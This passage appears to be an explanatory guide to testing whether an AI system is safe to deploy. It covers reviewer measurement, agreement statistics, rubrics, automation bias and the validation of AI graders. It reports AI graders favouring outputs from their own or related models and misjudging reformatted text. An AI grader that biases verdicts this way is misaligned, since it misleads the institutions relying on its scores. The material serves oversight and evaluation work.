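# Human review as a test of whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy in an institution

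## What the deployment decision requires and what human review contributes

Before a hospital, public agency or company deploys an AI system, people test it by reading a sample of its output and judging whether the work is good enough. The institution uses their findings to help decide whether to deploy the system. In many institutions, human review then becomes part of the system. A doctor signs the note that the software drafted, or a caseworker approves the decision it proposed, and the institution relies on that person to stop the software's mistakes. Getting a definite result from human review takes some statistics, some psychology of how people supervise machines, and a fair amount of administrative work, such as writing down what counts as an error.

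### One decision about one use

The organisation that supplies an AI system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. After the test, the deployer can release the system, release it with conditions (for example, only for simple cases, or only while a second person reads every refusal), or keep it out of use.

*Manage*, a chapter of the playbook that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes with its AI Risk Management Framework, distinguishes whether a system achieves its intended purpose from whether its deployment should proceed. A system can achieve its purpose and still not be worth deploying, because its risks outweigh a modest benefit or because a simpler method without AI would work as well. NIST is revising the framework, but this distinction does not depend on the edition.

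The verdict also covers only the use that the institution tested. In its framework, NIST adopts the international standard definition of validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". Even small changes in use can change the result. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) put 89 questions about food assistance to a chatbot built for caseworkers in Los Angeles. It got 85% right as multiple choice and 76% right when it had to write out answers to the same questions. An office whose staff type their questions freely would overestimate the chatbot's accuracy if it relied on the multiple-choice score.

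Suppose a benefits office decides 50,000 claims a year. An AI system drafts each decision, and a caseworker approves or changes the draft. If 4% of the drafts are wrong, that makes 2,000 wrong drafts a year. To decide whether to release the system, the office also needs to know how many of these its caseworkers catch, how much harm the rest do, and how often its caseworkers get claims wrong today, without AI.

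### The two jobs of human review

Before release, reviewers measure the system's performance by judging a sample of its outputs, and the institution infers from the sample how the system would perform on the rest. Reviewers can take their time, work from written rules and ask a colleague about a hard case. If they make a mistake, the measurement is slightly off, but no claimant is harmed.

Once the system is in use, reviewers are a safeguard. The caseworker has a queue of claims and a finished draft on the screen, and most of the drafts are correct. A mistake she misses goes out to a claimant. Her own performance now affects the outcome, so the office has to measure it too, even if the software scores well.

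The experiment by Gosciak and colleagues shows how much the two results can differ. The researchers built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions on California's version of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and had two quality-control experts confirm each answer. Scoring a chatbot against such a set uses human review as a measurement. They then recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations, each of whom answered 45 questions. A control group of 31 worked without chatbot suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside every question, and the researchers fixed the share of correct suggestions in advance, at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

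On questions the researchers had designed to be hard, caseworkers in the control group got 49% right, while those whose chatbot was 96–100% accurate got 76.3% right. That is a large gain, but copying every suggestion would have scored at least 96%, so the caseworkers were rejecting some good advice. They also accepted bad advice. On the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for some participants, caseworkers who saw the wrong suggestion answered correctly 18.5% of the time, against 38% for caseworkers who saw none. On the easy questions, the figure fell from 75% to about 30%, but only four of the 35 were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

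A test of the chatbot's answers alone would have produced a score of 96% or more and would not have revealed either problem. The researchers could not have found the problem by asking the staff either, because caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

These percentages will not carry over to another office. The participants advise applicants rather than decide claims, they spent well under a minute on a typical question, and more than a third failed a check on whether they were reading carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept those who failed in the main analysis because divided attention is normal in the job, which seems right for a study of working conditions. Human accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, then began to lag behind it. The safer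 conclusion is that a deployer cannot infer its reviewers' performance from the software's score.

Studies in medicine have produced a similar pair of findings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, in which evaluators often rated the drafts at least as good as clinicians' own replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 such drafts to check, four of which contained errors. According to PC Med Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed on average about two thirds of the faulty drafts.

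Review can also work well. *For the record*, a survey of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in clinical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. A disability supplement missing from a benefits draft is an omission of this kind.

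### What makes oversight effective

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight as a safeguard. It is "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a caseworker's signature on every file is effective oversight only if it makes harm to claimants less likely or less severe.

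They describe three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** People take over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the benefits office the software might return no draft for a claimant with income from abroad, and a caseworker would decide the claim from scratch.
- **Error detection.** People recognise a wrong output and decide whether to override it. Here the caseworker gets no warning, since the wrong draft looks like all the others.
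- **Synergy.** People override the wrong outputs and leave the correct ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would separately.

Handover, error detection and synergy each require different evidence. To rely on handover, the benefits office must know that the software stops when it should and that caseworkers can still decide a claim unaided. To rely on error detection, it needs the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that a human reviewer detects and corrects. To rely on synergy, it also needs the false override rate, which is the share of correct AI outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes, and a comparison with the person alone and the system alone. The caseworkers whom Gosciak and colleagues paired with the best chatbots did better than the control group but worse than the chatbots alone, so those pairings did not reach synergy.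 An office may decide that it does not need synergy, but it should still say which level it is relying on, because a caseworker who handles handovers well may be poor at spotting errors.

Gaube and colleagues also set out the conditions that oversight requires. The relevant information must reach the reviewer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer also needs the authority, skill and time to act. If the office's screen shows the draft but not the payslips behind it, even a careful reviewer cannot tell that the software misread a claimant's income. Gaube and colleagues warn that when such conditions are missing, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which the reviewer is responsible for harm but lacks the means to prevent it. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion article about US federal agencies, similarly argues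 that a reviewer may formally satisfy a requirement while lacking the information, expertise or time to challenge the system.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that reviewers have been trained, that they have been told about automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), and that there is a stop button. Or the institution can run an empirical test, in which reviewers oversee the system for a set period while someone records whether they detect erroneous outputs and correctly override them. The checklist is cheap, but an office could tick every box while its caseworkers approved every draft unread. The empirical test costs money and requires expertise, its results may not transfer to another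 setting, and it remains unclear how often an institution should repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. But a deployment decision that relies on human review as a safeguard depends on how often reviewers catch and correct errors, and only the empirical test measures that.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed test that scores every system or version on the same cases in the same way. A benchmark meant to support a deployment decision has six parts.

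| Part | What it fixes | In the invented benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the system has to do, and with what information | Draft a decision from the claim file |
| Cases | The inputs on which the test runs | A sample of claims like those the office receives |
| Indicator | The number that the test produces | The share of drafts that are wrong |
| Human reference judgement | The verdict on an output, reached by qualified reviewers under written rules, against which the system is scored | Experienced caseworkers' verdict on each sampled draft |
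| Pass mark | The value that the indicator must reach for release | A ceiling on the share of wrong drafts |
| Decision rule | What the institution does at each possible result | Release below the ceiling; release for simple claims only if those alone pass; otherwise do not release |

The question set that Gosciak and colleagues built has the first four parts. The task is to answer questions about food assistance rules, the cases come from errors that auditors commonly find, the indicator is the share of correct answers, and the reference judgement is the answer that two experts confirmed. The set has no pass mark or decision rule, and it needs neither for research. A deployer that uses a published benchmark has to add both, because otherwise no score can count as a failure. The deployer also has to check whether the indicator suits its own purpose. NIST advises organisations to choose procedures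 and metrics that show whether a system is fit for purpose and functions as claimed.

The table describes a test of the software. A test of the caseworkers has the same six parts, but the task is to check drafts, the cases include some drafts with known mistakes, and the indicators are the catch rate and the false override rate.

### Basic error terms

A false positive is a finding that something is present when it is absent, and a false negative is a failure to find something that is present, so both terms depend on what is being checked for. If an AI system is meant to detect entitlement to a benefit, its false positive is an award to someone who does not qualify, and its false negative is a refusal to someone who does. The caseworker who reviews the system's draft decision is looking for errors, so her false positive is an objection to a correct draft, and her false negative is approval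 of a wrong one. If the system proposes an award to someone who does not qualify and the caseworker approves it, the same mistake is a false positive for the system and a false negative for the caseworker. The residual error rate is the share of final decisions that are wrong after human review, including both errors that caseworkers miss and errors they introduce.

Severity is the amount of harm an error does. NIST treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and an error rate captures only the probability. Suppose that 1,900 of the office's 2,000 wrong drafts give a payment date that is a day out, and the other 100 wrongly refuse a family housing support. Another system might produce 100 wrong dates and 1,900 wrongful refusals. Both systems would have an error rate of 4%, but the second would be less safe because it would wrongly refuse support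 to many more families.

A confidence limit is the highest or lowest true rate compatible with a sample at a stated level of confidence. The office needs one because it sees only the drafts its reviewers have read, so it never observes the true rate of 4%. If the reviewers read 400 drafts drawn at random and find 16 wrong, the sample rate is 4%, but a somewhat worse system could have produced the same sample by luck. At 95% confidence the upper limit is about 6%, which would mean 3,000 wrong drafts a year instead of 2,000. An office that wants assurance that the rate is no worse than 5% therefore does not have it yet.

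### The order of the work

For the benefits office, the work has seven steps. The office must set the sample size and the pass mark before any reviewer scores a case, because anyone who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one the system meets.

1. Define errors: what makes a draft wrong, and how severe each kind of error is.
2. Measure the outputs by scoring a sample of drafts against the human reference judgement.
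3. Measure the reviewers, under conditions close to those of an ordinary working day.
4. Size the sample so that the confidence limits are narrow enough to tell a pass from a fail.
5. Set the pass mark, with the error rate of the present process in view.
6. Check the benchmark: whether its cases resemble the claims that actually arrive, and whether its score measures what the office thinks it measures.
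7. Decide whether to release the system, release it with conditions, or keep it out of use.

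## Building the human judgement against which outputs are scored

People have to decide what makes a draft wrong and read a sample before the benefits office can know whether 4% of its drafts are wrong. Their verdicts form the human reference judgement. A flaw in those verdicts distorts every figure the office later computes from them, including those used to check an AI grader (a model that scores another system's outputs in place of a human reviewer).

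Published research offers few procedures complete enough to copy. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, started from 9,172 papers presented at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 in which people evaluated long passages of generated text. The researchers then read 284 of them, all from 2024 and 2025, and checked each for 20 basic facts about the evaluation. The median paper reported seven. About half included the instructions given to reviewers, 46% reported how far the reviewers agreed, and around 30% explained how they settled disagreements. Mei and colleagues counted a fact as reported if the paper gave any information about it, so these figures overstate how fully the papers described their evaluations. Some of the papers may have followed good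 procedures without describing them, but a reader has no way to tell.

### What the output must achieve

In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate. Another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Both have read the answer carefully and neither has made a factual mistake, but they disagree because the first is judging whether the text is true and the second is judging whether it gets an eligible person into the scheme.

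Before scoring starts, someone with authority over the service has to write down what the person affected should be able to do or receive as a result of the output. Adding reviewers does not replace this step, because ten people who check only for accuracy will all pass an accurate output that fails the person. For the chatbot, the standard might be that a person who qualifies knows that they qualify, what to send, where and by when. For the benefits office, it might be that the claimant receives the right amount from the right date and, if refused, understands why and how to appeal.

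Even a clear purpose doesn't settle every case. If a citizen asks only whether she qualifies, failing an answer for omitting the deadline seems harsh when the deadline is eight months away, but not when it is on Friday. The institution also needs a rule for this in its rubric.

### A rubric with severity levels

A rubric is the set of written rules by which reviewers reach a verdict. It works best when it grades an error by what happens to the person, because reviewers otherwise tend to punish whatever looks strange on the page. An invented rubric for the two services could have four levels:

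| Severity | Consequence for the person | Chatbot answer | Benefits draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Loses a right or essential support, perhaps for good | Omits a deadline that is close | Wrongly refuses housing support |
| Major | Gets a wrong result that the office can put right later | Names the wrong form | Leaves out a disability supplement |
| Minor | Suffers a small inconvenience | Gives an old number for a desk that forwards calls | Gives a payment date that is a day out |
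| None | Suffers no disadvantage | Repeats a sentence | Uses clumsy wording |

Reviewers easily overlook omissions, so the rubric needs a separate rule for them, such as a list of what each type of output must contain. For an answer about a scheme, the list might include the eligibility rules, the documents required, the place to apply and the deadline. The reviewer marks each item as correct, wrong or absent, and rates an absent item by how serious the consequences of omitting it are. With this list, both reviewers of the chatbot answer would have marked the deadline as absent.

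Changing which errors a rubric counts can change the result even if the service stays the same. The US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General gives an example in its 2015 report *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*. In January 2012 the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that runs the SNAP food assistance program, raised the smallest payment error it counted from $25 to $50. Underpaying a family by $40 a month counted as an error in December but not in January. There are decent reasons to ignore small sums, but an institution that moves the threshold after seeing its results cannot compare them with earlier ones. It is safer to set the threshold in advance and report the number of errors at every severity level.

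Reviewers also need a way to record that they cannot decide, for instance because a payslip is missing from the file. Medical tests that return unclear results raise the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* warns that discarding such results will probably bias the estimate of a test's performance. One option it gives is to calculate performance twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. The benefits office could likewise calculate its error rate twice, counting all undecided drafts first as correct and then as wrong. A wide gap between the two rates would mean that the files or the rubric need work before the test can show whether the system is safe enough to deploy.

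### Cases from real traffic

The cases should be a random sample of what the service receives. If a chatbot has not yet launched, the institution can sample the questions that people already send by email or ask by telephone. Questions that staff invent tend to be better spelled and easier to answer than real ones.

A common mistake, which medical researchers call spectrum bias, is to test only on the easy cases. The FDA describes studies that test a device on very healthy people and people with severe disease but leave out the intermediate patients, who are harder to diagnose. This makes the device look better than it will in use. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it tested the software only on claims with complete files and left out claimants with three part-time jobs or a missing tenancy agreement. Archived claims are a convenient source, but the office has to include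 the unclear ones.

A random sample will contain few rare cases, so the office may want to add difficult claims, but it should report their results separately. Suppose it reviews 300 random claims, of which 12 drafts are wrong (4%), and 100 difficult ones, of which 20 are wrong (20%). Pooling them gives an error rate of 8%, which describes neither the ordinary workload nor the difficult claims. In the Hindustan Times, Tallam advises buyers to ask for both results and refuse an unexplained mixture.

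### Choosing and training reviewers

A department official can tell whether the chatbot has quoted a rule accurately, but citizens need to judge whether they can follow the instructions. Tallam argues that neither group can stand in for the other. Her examples from India include a reply in Telugu full of administrative jargon that no farmer understands, and a reply in flawless Hindi that cites a procedure replaced three months earlier. A language teacher would pass the Hindi reply. One solution is to divide the rubric so that officials score the legal content, while people who have used the service or advise its users score whether someone could act on the answer.

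Reviewers should also have nothing to gain from the result. Mei and colleagues found that 13% of the papers that described their reviewers had used their own authors. US states check samples of their own SNAP payments, and in 2015 the federal government paid bonuses for low error rates and imposed penalties for high ones. In an audit report that year, the USDA Office of Inspector General called this a conflict of interest and recommended that the federal agency consider having its own staff or an unaffiliated third party do the reviewing. An AI provider's staff have the same conflict when their system is reviewed, and so does a project manager whose budget depends on the launch.

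Mei and colleagues' training procedure shows how much effort a shared standard takes. Their three assistants already had experience reading research papers. Over three weeks, they attended an introductory meeting, coded ten papers alone, compared their answers with the lead authors' in individual discussions, and then coded five more. The discussions also exposed ambiguous definitions, which the team rewrote. Each assistant received separate papers only after this training, and one of the lead authors later rechecked 105 papers that others had coded. A benefits office can train its reviewers the same way on practice drafts, provided that it keeps these out of the final test.

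### Judging without an AI suggestion

Each reviewer should reach a verdict alone, before seeing a colleague's verdict or a model's. The clearest evidence for hiding the model's answer comes from an experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), published by the Association for Computational Linguistics. The experiment involved 410 crowdworkers (350 according to the abstract in the conference proceedings). In the main part, five workers read each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

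A control group saw only the excerpt. Three other groups also saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4, presented in one of three ways: as plain text, as text labelled as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. The researchers accepted a theme if at least three of the five workers had chosen it. The control group confirmed 40% of GPT-4's themes, while the groups that saw the suggestions confirmed between 81% and 87%. With a threshold of four votes, the share still rose from 24% in the control group to between 56% and 65% in the other groups. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase.

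Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the human labels, as a benchmark would, using the F1 score. This runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 on average against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text. When the researchers repeated the procedure with suggestions from Llama 3.1, another language model, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. An institution with a pass mark of 0.7 would have rejected both models using the control group's labels and accepted both using the labels of workers who had seen the suggestions.

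GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Workers in the control group spent 54 seconds on an excerpt, while those who saw suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds, although part of the difference may come from an extra question they were asked about how useful the suggestions were. The workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers, so a manager who asked them how the work was going would hear a favourable report even though they were no faster.

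The size of this effect may not carry over to a benefits office. The task was deliberately ambiguous, the workers were not specialists, and their unaided agreement was only low to moderate, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been better than the workers' own labels. An earlier study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), found students more resistant. Those who received good suggestions accepted about 70% of them, a share that held steady over two rounds, and their labels were more accurate and more consistent. The study concluded that they had remained critical. These results may justify using suggestions to produce labels quickly, but in a benchmark, a reviewer who accepts a wrong suggestion misses an error that the test was meant to find.

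A reviewer can decide the claim from the file, write down the amount and the start date, and only then open the draft decision and compare. For the chatbot, she can look up the official rules and list the points a complete answer needs before she reads what the chatbot wrote. This takes longer than checking a finished text. An office that does not have the staff time to do this for the whole sample could do it for a randomly chosen part and compare the error rates from the two methods.

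### Measuring how far reviewers agree

Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same 200 chatbot answers, with these invented results:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| First reviewer fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

**Percentage agreement** is the share of outputs on which the reviewers gave the same verdict. Here it is (170 + 10) / 200, or 90%.

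Two people who hardly read the answers could agree almost that often. Each reviewer passes 90% of the answers. If both passed answers at random at that rate, they would both pass an answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% of the answers by chance.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula, in which Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance:

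κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The reviewers agreed 90% of the time, compared with the 82% expected by chance, so they achieved eight of the 18 percentage points possible above chance.

A known weakness of kappa is that it depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If the reviewers had both passed 90 answers, both failed 90 and split on the same 20, agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the objection that two experts may both pass most outputs because they correctly recognise that most are good, and kappa gives them no credit for this. A low kappa therefore does not prove that reviewers are careless, especially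 when failures are rare.

The full table is more informative than either summary. The second reviewer agreed with 170 of the first reviewer's 180 passes (94%) but only 10 of the 20 fails (50%). The FDA recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative results for this reason. These two reviewers do not agree on what counts as a failure, and failures matter most in a safety test.

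**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). For the 200 answers, observed disagreement is 0.10 and expected disagreement is about 0.18, which gives an alpha of 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it can handle any number of reviewers, outputs that some of them did not see, and ordered scales on which a split between "critical" and "none" should weigh more than a split between "minor" and "none". Hayes and Krippendorff propose it as the standard measure in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. A benefits office with six reviewers, each reading part of the sample and using four severity levels, would need alpha or a similar measure.

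The office should calculate any agreement statistic on enough cases, from the verdicts that reviewers gave before any discussion. Mei and colleagues measured their own agreement on five papers. Their article reports kappas for multiple-choice questions of 0.52 and 0.46 in one place and of 0.25 to 0.3 in another.

### Why agreement does not prove correctness

Reviewers can agree with each other because they share a misunderstanding. Training can make this worse, because reviewers who learn the rules from one supervisor also learn that supervisor's mistakes.

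A worked example from the FDA shows how many errors a reviewer can miss by checking only the cases where two tests disagree. In the example, 220 patients take both a new diagnostic test and an older, imperfect one, and a reference method establishes who has the disease. The two tests agree on 211 patients (95.9%), but both are wrong about seven of them. The new test makes eight errors in all, so someone who investigated only the nine disagreements would find only one of its errors.

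Reviewers' verdicts therefore need a check against something outside the group. In the benefits office, this could be the regulations, the claimant's original documents or the outcome of an appeal. The office should check some cases on which its reviewers agreed, as well as those on which they disagreed.

### Settling disagreements, and keeping some of them

Adjudication is the procedure that settles a case on which reviewers disagree. Before applying it, the institution should find out why they disagreed, because the remedy depends on the cause. Tallam's article in the Hindustan Times separates several situations:

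- A reviewer overlooked a date. The institution corrects the verdict.
- The rubric did not mention deadlines. The institution amends the rubric and rechecks the batches that reviewers have already scored.
- The citizen's question lacked essential information. The right output would have been a request for clarification, and a guess should fail.
- The reviewers hold different priorities, for instance over whether a customer service bot should offer an immediate refund or try to fix the fault first. This is a policy decision for the institution, and a vote among contractors is no way to make it.

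Qualified reviewers may still disagree after all this. Two people may read the same refusal letter under the same rules, and one finds it clear while the other finds it cold and confusing. If readers of such letters differ in the same way, the disagreement is useful information about the letter, and forcing a single verdict would discard it. The institution can keep both verdicts and report the proportion of outputs that divided reviewers. It should also look at who disagreed. *Pluralistic Human Evaluation as a Mission-Readiness Signal for Deployed AI*, an abstract for a talk at MODSIM World 2026, argues that a model's average pass rate can look acceptable while disagreement from one group of reviewers points to a failure serious enough to block deployment. The abstract gives no figures, but the argument is plausible. If only the reviewers who grew up speaking Telugu fail the Telugu answers,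 a majority vote will discard the most useful verdicts in the set. Disagreement about entitlement to housing support is different, because where the regulations give one answer, the office has to find it.

For the cases that need a single verdict, the usual rules fail in different ways:

| Rule | Advantage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three or more reviewers | Cheap, and one careless reviewer cannot decide a case | Outvotes the one person who noticed an omission |
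| Senior reviewer decides | Quick and consistent | Turns one person's blind spots into the standard |
| Consensus after discussion | Brings out evidence that someone missed | Slow, and a confident or high-ranking reviewer can prevail without better evidence |

Among the papers that described how they combined reviewers' judgements, Mei and colleagues found majority voting in 38%, averaging in 24% and a consensus process in 17%. Averaging works poorly on a severity scale. If one reviewer rates a missing deadline as critical and another sees no error, the average is a moderate error, which neither reviewer believes is correct. For the same reason, a single well-documented report of a critical error should go to a knowledgeable adjudicator rather than to a vote.

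The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts can decide the result of the test. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 200 answers. Both fail 10 of them, and only one reviewer fails another 20. The failure rate is 5% if an answer fails only when both reviewers fail it, and 15% if one objection is enough. The institution therefore has to pick its rule before it sees the verdicts.

### The bias from re-checking only the failures

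Getting a second review of only the failed outputs raises the score, because that review can overturn failures but not passes. In the invented case, the first reviewer passed 180 answers and failed 20, a failure rate of 10%. If the second reviewer sees only those 20 and passes 10 of them, the rate drops to 5%. But she would also have failed 10 of the 180 answers she never saw. If she had reviewed all 200 and her verdicts had replaced his, the rate would have stayed at 10%.

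When a second reviewer checks only the failed answers, verdicts can move from fail to pass but never from pass to fail, so the failure rate can only fall or stay the same, however skilled the reviewer is. FDA points out that even a coin flip will improve apparent agreement between two tests if it is used only on the cases where they disagree. Flipping a coin for each of the 20 failed answers would clear 10 on average, as many as the second reviewer did. In FDA's example of 220 patients, re-testing the nine disagreements and correcting the older test's results accordingly raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test was right for only 96.4% of the patients.

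State benefits agencies have rechecked the cases their reviewers marked as errors more thoroughly than they searched the other cases for missed errors. The USDA Office of Inspector General visited eight states and found that seven sent the cases marked as errors to a committee, or put them through a similar process, before reporting to the federal agency. One state submitted 53 such cases in the 2012 fiscal year. The committee reduced or removed the error in 16, and the state's reported error rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%. In another state, the committee reduced or removed the error in 10 of 40 cases, and the rate fell from 2.23% to 1.89%. In one case, the committee cut an overpayment from $164 to $84 after averaging child support income over a longer period than usual and asking the recipient about unreported childcare costs. Some of the changes may have been fair to the households concerned.

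The USDA's Food and Nutrition Service objected to parts of the audit, including what it saw as neglect of other reasons why states' error rates had fallen. But its own later examination also found bias. In its *SNAP QC Update*, the agency reported "unacceptable bias" in the process and said it would assign corrected error rates to some states.

To be unbiased, a second review must be able to change passes to fails as well as fails to passes. The adjudicator should review every case on which the reviewers disagreed and a random sample of those on which they agreed, including both passes and fails, without seeing the earlier verdicts. If she reads 34 of the 170 answers that both reviewers passed and correctly fails one, that suggests about five missed failures among the 170, though the estimate is rough. An institution that re-checks only the failures cannot estimate how many its reviewers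 missed.

### Keeping the set away from developers

Once the verdicts are final, the people who build or tune the system should not see the cases. A developer who learns that the chatbot omitted the deadline for one housing scheme can add that deadline by hand, which raises the score without improving answers about any other scheme. The deployer should therefore hold the cases itself, run the test itself where it can, and record everyone who has had access.

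Under total secrecy, a provider learns only that its software failed, which is not enough to improve it. Food assistance agencies have the same problem when they separate quality reviewers from frontline staff. U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates* reports that too much separation lets the same errors recur, and that some states have found ways to share trend data without compromising the reviewers' independence. The benefits office can likewise tell the provider that the software often leaves out disability supplements, and supply new examples from outside the test set.

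Tallam notes in the Hindustan Times that holding test cases back from development does not make them representative of the people, languages and situations the system will have to handle. Reviewers' verdicts also go out of date. When a deadline or an income limit changes, an answer that reviewers passed in spring may be wrong by autumn, so each verdict needs a date and a note of the rules in force at the time.

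## Using AI graders to extend human review

Building a human reference judgement can take weeks and may produce verdicts on only a few hundred outputs. The invented benefits office issues 50,000 decisions a year and will want a new score each time the provider updates the software. Many institutions in this position use an AI grader. They give a language model the rubric and the output, and it returns a verdict. Researchers usually call this method "LLM-as-a-judge".

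AI grading costs very little. For *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judges, grading all of one model's answers cost between $4.43 and $5.91, or six to eight cents an answer. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, found that their best grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts while using several orders of magnitude less time and money. But matching non-experts is a weak standard for an office whose reference judgement comes from experienced caseworkers.

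### Checking the grader against people

Before relying on an AI grader, the office has to show that the grader's verdicts match the human reference judgement on the same task. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, describes one way to do this. Three legal experts graded the answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. The researchers then tested three candidate graders and kept the one whose scores correlated best with the experts' scores.

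Correlation shows whether an AI grader ranks outputs in the same order as the experts, but applying a pass mark also requires accurate scores. A grader that scores every output ten points too high can correlate perfectly with the experts and still pass a system they would fail. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a detailed rubric raised the correlation between grader and experts from 0.20 to 0.62, but the grader still overrated the outputs.

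Overall agreement can also mislead, because it can be high by chance when errors are rare, as it can between two human reviewers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 graders and reports that correcting for chance agreement lowered their scores by 34 to 41 percentage points on one widely used test.

The office therefore needs to know both the grader's **sensitivity**, the share of wrong drafts it flags, and its **specificity**, the share of correct drafts it passes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, shows why one overall figure isn't enough. The study tested graders on 32 records of AI agents at work, half edited to break the rubric's rules and half edited to comply. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 correctly. But Opus missed five of the 16 violations and flagged one acceptable record, while Gemini missed two violations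 and flagged four acceptable records.

The office also needs a separate sensitivity figure for serious errors, such as wrongful refusals of housing support.

### Length, order and related models

The Berkeley-led team that formalised AI grading in 2023 also documented some of its faults, including a preference for longer answers and for whichever answer came first, according to Spurthi Tallam in the Hindustan Times.

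*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the preference for the first answer has "almost disappeared" from the 2026 graders it tested. However, *Reliability without Validity* found a severe order effect in two graders already in commercial use, even though both gave nearly the same verdicts when the test was repeated. Repeating a test in the same order can't reveal this fault, so anyone comparing two answers should run the grader in both orders. A grader that scores one benefits draft at a time avoids the problem.

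Studies disagree about how much a draft's length biases AI graders. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a length bias in all five of the 2026 graders it tested, while *Reliability without Validity* found only a very small one across the 21 it tested, using a single rubric for comparing pairs. An office can check its own grader by padding some drafts without changing their content and seeing whether the verdicts change.

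Graders may also favour outputs from their own model or a related one, as reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). *FrontierFinance* dropped one model from its analysis because the matching grader overrated it. The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, a Claude grader ranked a newer Claude model lower than the graders from Google and OpenAI did. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) concludes from 615 questions that changing the grader did not significantly alter how the tested models compared.

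A deployer, though, usually has to decide whether one system clears a pass mark. On the same 1,000 tasks, the three graders in *MCP-Atlas* gave average pass rates of 62.3%, 63.9% and 65.4%. A system close to its pass mark could pass with one grader and fail with another. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat such shifts as a threat to the measurement's validity. The office should therefore choose the grader and its version before the test, and the grader should preferably come from a different model family than the system it scores.

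Several AI graders help less than several people, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a study of the errors that Jev, a specialised grading model, made most confidently. About 96% of the verdicts from general language models on those cases repeated Jev's wrong answer.

### Reformatted text

Dev and colleagues also tested whether graders kept their verdicts when only a text's layout changed, for example through extra spaces, blank lines or indentation. They used four graders and about ten texts per test. The figures below are the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one.

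| Change to the text | Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | Harmful content, yes or no | Security misuse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only (three versions) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
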